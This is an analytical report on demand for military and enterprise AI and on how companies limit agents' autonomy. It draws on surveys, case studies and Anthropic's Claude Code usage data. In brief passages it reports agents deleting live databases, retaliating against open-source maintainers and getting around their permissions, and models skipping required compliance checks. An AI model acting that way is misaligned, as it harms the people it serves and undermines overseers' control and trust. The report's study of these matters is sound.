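Buyers asked for much of this technology before vendors offered it. Soldiers' needs shaped Delta, and the Pentagon started Project Maven and continued it after its best-known supplier withdrew. Palantir, a vendor, may have led on the language-model features. In 2023, when such features were still only planned, it published a demonstration of an assistant that proposed battle plans.

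The choice between narrow and general products hardly arises on a small drone, where a general model would have to be useful enough to justify its extra cost. In the command post, buyers chose a broader product when they replaced several systems with Maven, perhaps because moving data between separate systems took so much time. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that people used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

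Soldiers in Ukraine have kept using these systems through years of war, and they have strong reason to drop equipment that doesn't work. Their continued use is better evidence of demand than any office pilot, though it is weak evidence of demand in peacetime. It is harder to judge how long US demand for Maven will last. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a program of record, a formal status that brings stable funding (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026)), so it may survive even if some of its users lose interest.

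Drones are hard to judge by the fourth test, because a unit may give a drone more autonomy because its link has failed, not because its software has improved. Missions with a dependable link are more informative. If units let reliable software choose targets on those missions too, they want autonomy for its own advantages. If they use it only when jamming leaves no alternative, they would probably go back to pilots once better radios were available.

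### Spending on weapons and on frontier models

The available figures measure different things, but they give some idea of scale.

| Purchase | Amount | Type of figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier models from four companies, 2025 | Up to $800 million | Combined contract ceilings |
| Palantir's Maven contract | More than $1 billion | Contract ceiling |
| Maven and a related system, Joint Fires Network | $2.3 billion | Request for fiscal 2027 |
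| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | About $54 billion | Request for fiscal 2027 |

The drone request is more than 60 times the combined ceiling for frontier models. This ratio doesn't measure how much more the Pentagon values narrow AI, because drones are hardware that an army must keep replacing, while one model can serve a million people. The table also omits the nearly $30 billion the department requested for computing, some of which would run general models.

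Maven is a fairer comparison because it is also software, and its contract ceiling is only slightly higher than the four model contracts' combined ceiling. But the two categories overlap, because Maven itself uses a frontier model.

The Pentagon's treatment of the two products may be more informative than the sums. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which meant Claude had to be removed from Maven. Six days later, his deputy ordered that Maven become a permanent program. The dispute was about contract terms rather than generality, but the department evidently considered the general model replaceable and the targeting system worth keeping.

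## What companies say in surveys about buying AI agents

Most of the public evidence about what private companies want from AI comes from surveys. In 2026, more companies reported using agents than a year earlier, but many of them wanted a person to approve an agent's actions before it took them. Nearly all of these surveys come from firms that sell AI or related services, and their definitions of an agent differ.

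### How many companies use agents

The most detailed survey is *The state of AI in 2026*, by the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). It collected answers from 1,719 people in 97 countries between May 4 and June 8. The survey asked how far each organisation was using agents in each part of its business. It defined agents as systems that run on large general-purpose models, act in the real world, and can plan and carry out several steps of a job on their own. Among organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% were scaling agents in one or more business functions, up from 27% in 2025. Among smaller organisations, the figure stayed at 22%.

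An agent can meet this definition and still stop for approval before every step. A company counts as having scaled agents even if it has done so in just one function. Across all industries, no more than 12% of organisations had scaled agents in any one function, although 31% of technology companies had done so in software engineering.

About 47% of respondents said their organisations were scaling chatbots across the enterprise, compared with about 20% for coding agents and a similar share for other agents. This suggests that broad tools have spread faster than autonomous ones, but chatbots are also older and easier to install, so the difference may not last.

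McKinsey looked separately at the 6% of respondents who reported the largest profits from AI. These companies used more of every kind of AI. For example, 44% were scaling specialised AI tools, compared with 24% of other respondents, and 40% were scaling agents other than coding agents, compared with 15%. These figures show no sign that agents replace narrow tools at the companies that use agents most. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it benefits if other companies want to copy this group.

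The accounting and advisory firm KPMG, which sells AI advice, surveys leaders of large US companies every quarter. In its *Agent Deployment Accelerates as Organizations Build Confidence Through Early Wins* (2025), 42% had deployed agents, up from 11% two quarters before. The figure was 55% in the first quarter of 2026 and 53% in the second, according to KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026). KPMG reports 62% for the third quarter.

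The long rise from 11% is too large to be chance, but the latest increase is doubtful. The second-quarter survey had 204 respondents, and if the third-quarter sample was about the same size, chance alone could produce a nine-point difference. KPMG also describes the 62% in one place as companies deploying agents and in another as companies "building, testing, or deploying" them, which would include companies that have only run a trial. Its figures for systems of several agents don't match either. The September page gives 6% for each of the previous two quarters, but the June release gave 9% and 18%.

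Government statistics are a useful check on sponsored surveys because the agency collecting them has nothing to sell. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples about 1.2 million businesses, found in mid-2025 that roughly 9% used AI to produce goods or services. McKinsey's figure for regular AI use that year was 88%. Likely reasons for the gap are that most US businesses are very small, the Census question was narrower, and people interested in AI are more likely to answer a survey about it. The Census figure is more than a year old and covers all AI, not just agents. Even so, the sponsored surveys mostly describe large companies and enthusiasts, who may account for much of the spending but are not typical businesses.

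### What companies let agents do

PYMNTS, a news and research company that covers payments, surveyed 60 senior technology executives in May for *Wholesale Writes the AI Playbook* (2026), asking how much authority their companies would give an agent today. All worked at US companies with at least $1 billion in revenue: a third in retail, a third in construction and manufacturing, and a third in wholesale and distribution. Fifty-five would let an agent look up information but not act on it, four would give it no access, and one would allow some actions with human approval. PYMNTS calls the figures "directional" because the sample is small.

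These companies wanted AI to help with many kinds of work but to take almost no autonomous action. The average wholesale firm used it for 35 of the 75 tasks on PYMNTS's list, including drafting contracts and watching for security threats. This does not necessarily mean they wanted general systems, because the survey counted tasks, and a company could be using a different narrow product for each one.

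A later PYMNTS article, *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), says that companies limit their agents to looking things up. It presents a statement about what executives would allow as a fact about what their systems can do. In the same month, about half of the large US companies in KPMG's survey said they had deployed agents. The industries differ, but many companies probably also call a system an agent when it only finds information.

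IBM's survey with the research firm Oxford Economics gives a very different impression. According to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026), it covered 1,667 senior executives responsible for AI, in 33 geographies, between April and June. 48% of them said their agents can start and complete tasks that span workflows. But 73% had identified decisions that require human oversight, and 75% said governance, risk or compliance had delayed action by AI. So an agent that can complete a long task may still have to wait for a person at certain points. IBM sells AI systems and help with governing them, so both results suit its business.

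The wording of a survey question strongly affects the answers. Redmond Channel Partner (2026) reports that 98% of enterprise leaders surveyed by Caylent, a cloud services company, would let agents change live systems on their own "under specific conditions". Only someone who objects under all conditions could disagree. The safeguards respondents wanted even included approval gates, which could mean that a person signs off on the change.

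Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on a survey by the technology news site VentureBeat. In August, 56% of companies with autonomous agents said they let agents make certain changes to live systems after automated checks but no human review, or were preparing to do so within a year.

| Source | Subject of the question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
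| Redmond Channel Partner on Caylent's survey | Would allow autonomous changes to live systems under specific conditions | 98% |
| Plumb on VentureBeat's August survey | Allow some unreviewed changes to live systems, or are preparing to | 56% |
| EconoTimes on IBM's survey | Agents can start and complete tasks across workflows | 48% |
| PYMNTS | Would let an agent take some actions, with human approval | 2% (1 of 60) |

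The same executive could agree with the first statement in the table and reject the second, so comparing last year's answer to one of these questions with this year's answer to another would be a mistake.

Answers also vary with the respondent's job. Tricentis, which sells software testing tools, surveyed more than 2,500 technology and quality assurance (QA) leaders. Welsh (2026), in *We're adopting AI faster than we trust it*, reports that 81% of chief executives trusted AI-driven software delivery, but only 50% of QA directors did. The directors may know more about what goes wrong, or may be protecting their own jobs. Tricentis gains if companies think they need more testing.

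Fortune (2025) reports that 43% of 603 leaders surveyed in July 2025 trusted AI agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% kept them to supervised or less important work. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services ran the survey for Workato and Amazon Web Services, which sell automation and cloud services.

### The fall in VentureBeat's figures

VentureBeat's figure fell from 75% in July to 56% in August, but the June result makes it less clear that this was a sudden loss of trust.

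| | June | July | August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respondents | 157 | 108 | 140 |
| Allow unreviewed changes or are preparing to | 66% | 75% | 56% |
| Had an agent or AI feature pass internal tests and then fail customers in the past year | 50% | 49% | 61% |

The June results come from VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026). The July sample size and failure rate come from Renascence's summary, *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026).

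Chance alone probably did not cause the 19-point fall from July to August. If a share p of n randomly chosen companies says yes, the standard error, which measures the typical size of chance variation, is √(p(1 − p)/n). In August about 118 respondents had autonomous agents. Using all 108 respondents for July, the standard error of the difference between the two months is about 6 percentage points. The fall is about three times that, and a gap this large would occur by chance in random samples only about once in 500 tries.

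From June to August, however, the fall is only 10 points, which could easily be due to chance. July may have been unusually high. But if June's 66% included companies without autonomous agents, the comparable August figure is 47%, and the fall is again 19 points.

What companies said they were already doing also changed much less. In June, 34% let low-risk agents make changes without review. In August, 32% of companies with autonomous agents did, or 27% of all respondents. Either difference from June could be due to chance. The share preparing to allow such changes fell further, from 33% to 24% of companies with autonomous agents, or 20% of all respondents, so companies may have scaled back their plans without taking away permissions their agents already had.

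A different mix of respondents is the best explanation for the drop, but the difference Plumb mentions doesn't account for it. People with the final say on buying AI made up 53% of the August sample, up from 44% in July. In both months they were more willing than other respondents to allow unreviewed changes, so having more of them should have raised the August figure. The share of them who would allow such changes fell from 88% in July to 61% in August.

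The samples seem to have differed in other ways too. The reported share of companies using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% in July to 59% in August. Companies rarely change testing software that quickly, so it is more likely that different kinds of companies answered. The June and July samples also seem to have differed. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports that the share of companies that fully trusted automated checks nearly tripled between those two months. Each survey used a separate group of volunteers from VentureBeat's readers and panel members.

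Agent failures are a weaker explanation. The share of companies reporting a failure rose from 49% to 61%, but the question covers the previous 12 months, and 11 of those are the same in both surveys. For the rise to be real, many companies with no failures would need to have one within a month. This again suggests that the sample changed. In July, 85% of the companies that had had a failure allowed unreviewed changes or were preparing to, against 75% overall. The heaviest users of agents probably have both more failures and more automation, so this does not necessarily mean that failures make companies bolder.

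Publicised accidents could still have made buyers more cautious over a longer period. *The Governance Gap* describes agents deleting live databases and retaliating against volunteers who maintain open-source software. But it covers incidents only up to March 2026, so these cannot explain why trust would rise in July and collapse in August. Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development in September, after the survey. VentureBeat's data cannot show how much trust really changed, because that would require asking the same companies again.

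### Why adoption can rise while trust falls

Companies could be buying more agents even if trust in unsupervised agents really has fallen. The simplest explanation is that later buyers are more cautious. Suppose 40 out of 100 companies have agents, and 30 of those 40 allow unsupervised action. A year later, another 20 companies have bought agents, but only four of the new buyers allow it. Adoption has risen from 40% to 60%, while the share of companies with agents that allow unsupervised action has fallen from 75% (30 of 40) to 57% (34 of 60), even though no company has become more cautious.

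Companies may also start to use agents for work where mistakes do more harm. A company that moves its agent from sorting internal documents to approving refunds will want more supervision even if the agent has not become any worse.

Experience can also reduce trust. The communications company Sinch surveyed 2,527 senior decision makers, and 74% said their companies had withdrawn or shut down an agent that dealt with customers. The share was 81% among companies with the most developed oversight. These companies probably noticed more of the problems, although their agents may have been worse. The University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports that the most common trigger was the exposure of customer data. A company that has withdrawn one agent may well keep several others.

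The people who decide to buy agents often don't have to rely on them. IBM (2026) surveyed 2,000 technology executives between January and April, and four in five felt pressure from their chief executive to transform the company with AI, according to ESG Dive. Only 11% felt prepared for the number of agents they expected within a year. An executive in this position may install agents because the chief executive wants them, then require approval for everything the agents do.

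Companies' behaviour may also differ from what they say about trust. Harness, which sells software delivery tools, found that 74% of organisations were confident their tests would catch a failure serious enough to affect live systems, but only 19% had an automatic gate that blocks every bad release.

### Building software instead of buying it

In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with coding agents. The figure was 41% in technology and 17% in the public and social sector.

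These companies are using a general agent to build narrow software. Suppose a company cancels a $60,000 expense-claims program and spends $15,000 on a coding agent to build its own. It now spends less on narrow software and more on general AI, but it still has a program that only handles expense claims. So the finding shows demand for both coding agents and task-specific software, which fits Drexler's later view that general models make specialised products cheaper.

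It is difficult to say how much business homemade software takes from software sellers. A company that skipped one small feature counts the same as one that replaced its entire accounting system, and the published results don't show how well the homemade software works. For agents, however, *'AI Accountability' tops list of enterprise requirements for new AI tools* reports that 39% of business leaders had given up building their own in favor of ready-made ones, mainly because of security worries. The survey is by Jitterbit, which sells tools for connecting business software. A company could easily do both, by building its own expense program and buying a customer service agent.

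### Gartner's forecasts

People arguing about demand for agents often cite two forecasts that the research firm Gartner made in 2025. Gartner predicted that 40% of business applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%, and that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. Gartner sells research to both buyers and vendors of technology.

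Neither forecast is evidence of what buyers want. Even if 40% of applications do include an agent, software companies may have added agents to products that customers already had. That would show that vendors expected demand for narrow agents, but customers might never switch them on.

Cancelled projects may reflect weak demand, or strong demand for something that does not work yet. An article on longform.social featuring the Gartner analyst Anushree Verma attributes the expected cancellations to a mismatch between expectations and practice. Early trials have a narrow focus, clean data and heavy human oversight, and problems appear when companies remove these. If so, many buyers wanted more autonomy than they could get at an acceptable price.

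Later surveys cannot yet confirm the forecast. Hale (2026) reports in *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* that over half of firms have abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. But the figure covers all kinds of AI and counts firms rather than projects. If 100 firms have ten projects each and 60 of the firms abandon one project, then 60% of firms have abandoned a project but only 6% of projects have been abandoned.

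### What surveys can show about the four tests

Surveys are least helpful for determining whether buyers asked for agents before vendors offered them. The technology executives IBM surveyed felt pressure from their chief executives, but 70% said that teams were deploying AI faster than the IT department could track, which suggests demand from staff. Neither result shows where the chief executives or the teams got the idea. Researchers could learn more by asking who first proposed a particular agent and whether a vendor had already contacted the company.

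The surveys show whether companies have narrow or general products, but not what else they could have bought for the same money. Early users' experience gives some support to bounded agents. Lazzaro (2026), in *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, reports that Adobe, Salesforce and two other large companies found agents worthwhile with fewer, more targeted deployments. This is better evidence than a stated preference because the companies learned it by using agents, but four companies are a tiny sample, and Adobe and Salesforce also sell agents.

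Surveys can show whether companies keep using agents, provided the researchers also ask why. In KPMG's second-quarter survey, 41% of leaders said they would consider rewarding staff for using more AI, for instance with leaderboards. Use that depends on such rewards is weak evidence of demand. Some companies may also keep a model mainly because replacing it is so much work. In a VentureBeat survey from October, 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a live AI system within the past year. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports that 70% of those replacements took at least a few weeks of extra engineering. These replacement figures are stronger evidence about loyalty to a supplier than about whether companies want general agents, since a company can replace one general model with another.

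VentureBeat's question about unreviewed changes comes closest to testing whether buyers lift limits when reliability improves. But it does not record how often each company's agents make mistakes, so a company that keeps human review may have an unreliable agent or may simply want to stay in charge. When Caylent asked respondents what would speed up their use of agents, 83% rated stronger safeguards at least as highly as more intelligent models, which hints that a better model might not be enough for these buyers.

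Many executives expect to relax their limits. In the PYMNTS survey, two-thirds said their main five-year goal was AI that acts partly on its own under human oversight, and none expected full autonomy by then. In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 61% expected most agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them.

Such expectations are a poor guide to what companies will do. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year. A year later, only 14% reported that it had. McKinsey found the same pattern among the 552 people who answered both surveys, so a change in the sample does not explain the gap. To find out whether companies give agents more freedom as they improve, researchers would have to follow the same agents over time and record their error rates and which steps still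 need approval.

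## How companies restrict the agents they put to work

Most of the agents covered in *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) work within tight limits. The study, which first appeared in December 2025, surveyed 306 people who build agents and carried out 20 case studies by interviewing development teams. It covers 26 fields, including banking, health care and software. Builders usually know more than their company's executives about what its agents may do without permission. A company may set tight limits because it wants to stay in control or because the agent makes too many mistakes, and the two explanations lead to different forecasts.

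### Who took part

Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025. They found survey respondents at a Berkeley summit on agents and a developers' meetup, through an online course, and on social media. Only 86 of the 306 responses described a system in production or in a pilot, and the main results use just those. Every question was optional, so many figures are based on far fewer answers. For the case studies, they began with teams they knew at large technology companies and then looked for more variety. Fifteen of the 20 cases came from late-stage or mature organisations.

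This sample probably makes agents look more restricted than they are across the market. A company that builds its own agent usually has a particular job in mind. A company that subscribes to a general agent and lets staff use it as they like would hardly appear in the study, because it has built nothing. The study also concentrates on agents that reached users, much as Myers and Marquis studied only successful innovations, so it probably misses agents that companies cancelled after giving them too much freedom. But people who attend agent summits may allow more autonomy than the average company would. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

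### Short runs and fixed workflows

Sixty respondents with deployed agents said how many steps their agent could take before it needed a user's input. Twenty-eight said four or fewer and 13 said five to ten, which together make 68%. Ten said their agent could take tens of steps, and four said it had no limit. Even if the 60 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points.

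The 68% is an imperfect measure of how often people restrict agents, because some agents take few steps only because the job is short. An agent that looks up a holiday policy, for example, answers the question and waits for the next one. The survey also allowed the "user" to be other software, as it was for about 8% of deployed agents.

The case studies are better evidence of deliberate restriction. In 16 of the 20, developers fix the order of the steps in advance and the model does the work within them. Six teams gave their agents read-only access. Three kept theirs in a sandbox, a copy of the real system where mistakes do no harm. Another team gave its agent the same permissions as the person using it, but found that the agent could sometimes get around them.

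Agents still in development had more freedom than deployed ones. The number of steps rose when Pan and colleagues counted prototypes and research systems along with deployed agents. Either developers tighten the limits before release, or the freer prototypes tend not to be released.

These companies also had little need for speed, which weakens Gwern's argument that competition will remove people because they are slow. About two-thirds of deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 cases did not need an answer in real time. Some handled requests overnight. An agent that takes five minutes to do a job that used to take an hour still saves a lot of time, even if a person then has to read the result.

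Even with these limits, ten of the 12 respondents who had compared their agent with ordinary software or human work would choose the agent. However, they were judging systems they had helped to build.

### Who decides what in one deployed agent

One case study covers site reliability, the work of keeping a company's online systems running. Pan and colleagues merged similar cases to protect confidentiality, so its details may come from more than one team.

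Suppose a shop's payment page starts failing at night. The agent examines data from several layers of the company's systems. It uses a small model for simple subtasks, such as recognising a familiar pattern, and a large one for harder reasoning. It then writes a bug report and proposes a plan, such as undoing the latest software update. An engineer reads the plan and decides what to do.

| Decision | Who or what makes it |
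| --- | --- |
| What probably caused the failure | The model |
| Which repairs to propose | The model |
| Which subtasks go to the small model | The workflow that the developers designed |
| Whether the agent can change the live system | Fixed permissions, which rule it out |
| Whether to carry out a repair | The engineer |

The model does most of the difficult reasoning but cannot act on it. This is L1 on deVadoss's scale, an agent that drafts.

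Having a person review an agent's decisions takes a lot of work. *RecSys Factory* (2026) describes an agent that helps the Chinese technology company Tencent run its recommendation systems. The agent proposes changes to their settings, and an operator decides whether to accept them. Each new line of business takes three to six person-months of engineering and oversight to set up, and review takes another 40 to 80 hours a month. The developers accept this extra work because they want "autonomy at decision points, not over pipelines", but they warn that too much human review would destroy the agent's intended efficiency gains.

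### How one model supplies many services

Of the 20 case studies, 17 used closed frontier models, and 14 used off-the-shelf models with no further training. An agent that prepares insurance requests for nurses and one that investigates server failures could therefore run on the same model, and they differ mostly in the instructions, data and permissions that developers add.

Adding these layers can take very little text. About half of the deployed agents had instructions of fewer than 500 tokens, or a few hundred words. Another 12% had instructions of more than 10,000 tokens, often because the team had kept adding exceptions and company policies. Either way, the company writes new instructions for each service instead of training a new model, which is the saving Drexler pointed to in 2023.

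Bounded services work only if their boundaries are well designed. deVadoss proposes a written contract for each agent that lists its purpose, what it must not do, and the tools and data it may use. In deVadoss's test of 10,000 business tasks, agents designed this way completed 70.6% safely, compared with 45.2% for one general agent and 23.1% for a swarm of small agents without such controls. deVadoss devised both the test and the design that scored best, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the swarm's poor result is a reason to doubt that splitting work among narrow agents helps by itself.

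### The case that limits reflect unreliable models

Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* that the ten-step pattern suggests current restrictions "reflect genuine capability limitations". They had models do 150 customer support tasks for a simulated online retailer. In December 2025 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the tasks. In one task, the slightly older GPT-5 had to find support tickets that belonged under "returns". It missed a ticket from a parent who wanted a refund for something a child had bought without permission, even though the parent mentioned the package had arrived.

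But the best model in this test is now a year old, and although the result shows that unreliability was reason enough to limit agents, companies may have had other reasons too.

Errors also accumulate over a long job, which explains why a company might limit the number of steps. If an agent gets each step wrong 2% of the time and any mistake ruins the job, it completes a ten-step job 82% of the time and a 50-step job only 36% of the time. If the error rate falls to 0.2%, the agent can take about 100 steps and still succeed 82% of the time. So if a company limits steps because agents are unreliable, a tenfold drop in errors should lead it to allow roughly ten times as many steps.

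Developers' accounts mostly support this explanation. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed said they limited steps to keep agents reliable and to save time and computing costs. Of the 29 survey respondents who ranked their challenges, 11 put core technical performance first, a category that includes speed and scale as well as reliability. Five chose compliance and user trust, and one chose transparency and governance. In *State of Agent Engineering*, a report by LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, 32% of more than 1,300 professionals named quality as a top barrier to putting agents into production.

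However, many of these respondents are engineers, who may see mainly the technical obstacles. Pan and colleagues also asked respondents what determined the number of steps and offered four answers: the complexity of the problem, the unpredictability of the agent's planning, preset limits, or "I do not know". Respondents could not answer that their company wanted a person to decide or had a legal duty to involve one.

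### The case that companies prefer control

*To LLM, or Not to LLM* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais, 2026) reports on interviews with 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies. Some of their teams had delayed, restricted or avoided systems they considered technically capable because it was unclear who would answer for the results. One engineer said, "The breakthrough wasn't making the model better. It was making the role clearer." The sample is small, and all three companies have a reputation to protect, but the interviews are direct evidence that teams can keep limits on a system after they stop worrying about its capability. Some companies may also think agents are worth more with people involved, as 75% of leaders said in the Deloitte survey.

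Companies may also want to know in advance how an agent will do a job. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, measured how fixing the steps affects accuracy. In 15,475 trials, they gave four models written procedures for 13 kinds of business task. In some trials, the model saw the whole procedure and could decide how to proceed. In the rest, a server released one step at a time, waiting for the model to report each one finished. Fixed steps reduced the accuracy of the three more capable models by 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points. The weakest model did better with them, presumably because it no longer had to work out what came next.

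In one task, which resembled the background checks that banks make on business customers, the models often reached the right answer without doing the required checks. They skipped required checks in 31% to 49% of their correct answers when given the whole procedure, but in at most 8% when given one step at a time. The most capable model had one of the highest rates, at 48%. A bank that has to prove it made the checks cannot use such an answer, however accurate the model is.

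The benefit of fixed steps depends on how strictly one defines following the procedure. Schabert and Peters counted a model as following it if it used at least half of the expected tools. When they required every tool, two of the capable models did slightly worse with fixed steps. Schabert works for Amazon Web Services, which sells services for running agents. Still, a company that uses fixed steps despite the loss of accuracy values predictability over accuracy, and it may keep using them as models improve.

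The two explanations, together with legal duties, lead to different predictions.

| Reason for the limit | What should happen once errors become rare |
| --- | --- |
| The model is unreliable | The company allows longer runs and drops approvals, starting where mistakes are cheap or reversible |
| The company wants to make the decision itself | It keeps approving important actions even when checking costs more than it saves |
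| The company wants a predictable process | It keeps the fixed steps but may stop approving each result |
| The law requires a person to decide | It keeps the approval until the law changes |

### What has changed since the study

Testing these predictions requires knowing whether agents have become more reliable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions and made some of the tools fail. Accuracy rose a great deal over those two years, but reliability improved only a little overall. Reliability improved moderately on a customer service test and hardly at all on a test of general assistance.

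Equally accurate agents can differ in reliability, which depends on whether a user can tell when an agent will fail as well as how often. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that succeeds in 90% of its attempts at every task scores 0.64, while one that always succeeds at 90% of tasks and always fails at the rest scores 1. Both are 90% accurate, but a company can let the second agent work alone on the tasks it always completes. The first might fail at any task, so a person has to check all its work.

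A company that kept its limits while benchmark scores rose may have done so because it saw its agent still failing unpredictably, rather than because it preferred control. But the newer models broke rules less often, and their estimates of their own accuracy were more realistic, so companies could reasonably have loosened some limits.

There is some evidence that companies have loosened their restrictions on agents. Krishna (2026), in *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI*, reports that the share of organisations requiring human review of high-risk actions fell from 40% to 25% in the six months to July 2026, while the share letting agents take such actions with nobody involved rose from 11% to 26%. The figures come from JumpCloud, which sells software for managing access to company systems and gains if customers worry about agents. If the figures are right, they count against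 the idea that companies value control for its own sake, because companies that did would give up control over high-risk actions last. But the change seems too fast for better reliability to explain all of it. Pressure to keep up with competitors may also have contributed, or different companies may have answered the later survey.

PYMNTS (2026) describes an even faster change. In August 2025, 98.3% of chief product officers at large companies refused to give agents meaningful autonomy, and by November only 63.3% did. Yet in the same firm's survey the following May, almost no technology executives would let an agent act. Product officers may be bolder than technology executives, so the two surveys don't establish a trend in either direction. VentureBeat's figures, which fell sharply in August 2026, have a similar problem.

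Other surveys suggest that limits have not stopped adoption. In a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 technology workers, covered in SecurityBrief's *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (2026), the use of agents at work rose from 31% to 59% in a year, although most organisations still limited the agents' autonomy. People verify 69% of agents' decisions at large companies, according to a survey by the monitoring company Dynatrace cited in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026). Dynatrace reports on its website that difficulty in defining when an agent may act alone is a barrier for 45% of organisations, so the limits at many companies may not yet reflect a settled preference.

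None of these surveys records agents' error rates, so they cannot cleanly separate the two explanations. Pan and colleagues are working on direct audits of deployed systems, which could separate them better. For now, unreliability seems the better explanation for short runs and frequent approvals, since developers give it as their reason and some companies already appear to be dropping approvals. Fixed workflows may last longer because they give a company a known process and also reduce mistakes.

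### Legal duties that better models would not remove

Companies also have to answer for what their agents do. Rabanser and colleagues cite a report on a British Columbia ruling that confirmed companies remain liable for information their chatbots provide. Liability makes each mistake more expensive but does not by itself require human approval, so a model that makes few enough mistakes could still work unchecked.

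A rule that a person must make the decision applies however good the model is. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, give the example of an agent that prepares patients to leave hospital. It may read a patient's chart and compare lists of medicines by itself. It may draft discharge instructions, but a clinician has to approve them. It may never sign a discharge order, even if it has never made a mistake.

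Many oversight rules are less strict than this. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi explain in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the EU's AI Act relies on people being able to monitor a high-risk system, intervene and override it. The Act doesn't necessarily require them to approve every action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to use an agent's record to decide when to relax approval requirements. If regulators follow that advice, many legal limits will loosen as models improve.

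Audit duties also restrict agents. According to *Auditable Agents* (2026), an auditor must be able to establish what the agent did, in what circumstances, whether it followed the stated policy and who was responsible. The auditor also needs a record that nobody could have altered unnoticed. An agent that works alone could meet these conditions if it keeps good records. Audit duties are therefore a reason to use fixed steps and detailed logs, but not necessarily to have a person approve each action.

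Approval doesn't guarantee a useful record either. *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that many companies handle approvals outside the system that runs the agent. The agent's log may then show that someone approved a payment, but not what evidence that person saw.

Better models may also make the people who approve their work worse at reviewing it. Mitchell and colleagues draw on Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about what is going on. Someone who has approved a thousand correct refunds in a row is poorly prepared to notice the next wrong one. Legally required approval could then become a formality.

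## Coding agents and how much autonomy their users grant

Agents have spread furthest in software engineering, where 31% of technology companies in McKinsey's survey were scaling them. A company that runs a coding agent can see how long it worked, what it did and when its user stepped in. These records are better evidence of what people want than an executive's answer to a survey.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of these records. The first covers sessions in Claude Code, and the second is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from products that thousands of customers have built on Claude. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but it sees its customers' tool calls one at a time and cannot tell how they relate to one another.

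### How long Claude Code works before it stops

A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn takes about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed over the months Anthropic studied. Only the very longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Someone who gives Claude 50 instructions a day would see a turn that long about once a month.

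The rise was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. It also cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that the figures are not directly comparable, since METR's refers to how long a person would need, not how long the model runs. Few users would also leave an agent alone on a job it fails half the time. Better models could still have caused the smooth rise if users took a few weeks to learn what each one could do.

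### Approving less and interrupting more

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Anthropic attributes the increase mainly to users gradually coming to trust the agent.

Part of the rise may instead have occurred because users who approve actions manually are more likely to quit. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users approve everything automatically, and 50 of the other 80 quit because they find the approvals tedious. The share of users who approve everything automatically then rises from 20% to 40%, although nobody has changed their habits.

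Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. In 32% of interruptions, the user was correcting Claude or adding technical details it lacked. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That seems plausible, though experienced users may also set harder tasks that go wrong more often.

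Claude also limits its own autonomy. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it, most commonly to offer them a choice between approaches. This resembles level 3 on the scale by Feng and colleagues, where the agent leads and consults its user.

Among Anthropic's customers, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, as Gwern's argument about delay implies. These percentages are rough because Claude classified the calls and sometimes found human involvement where there was none. It also could not see any review that happened later, outside the conversation.

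### What users still decide

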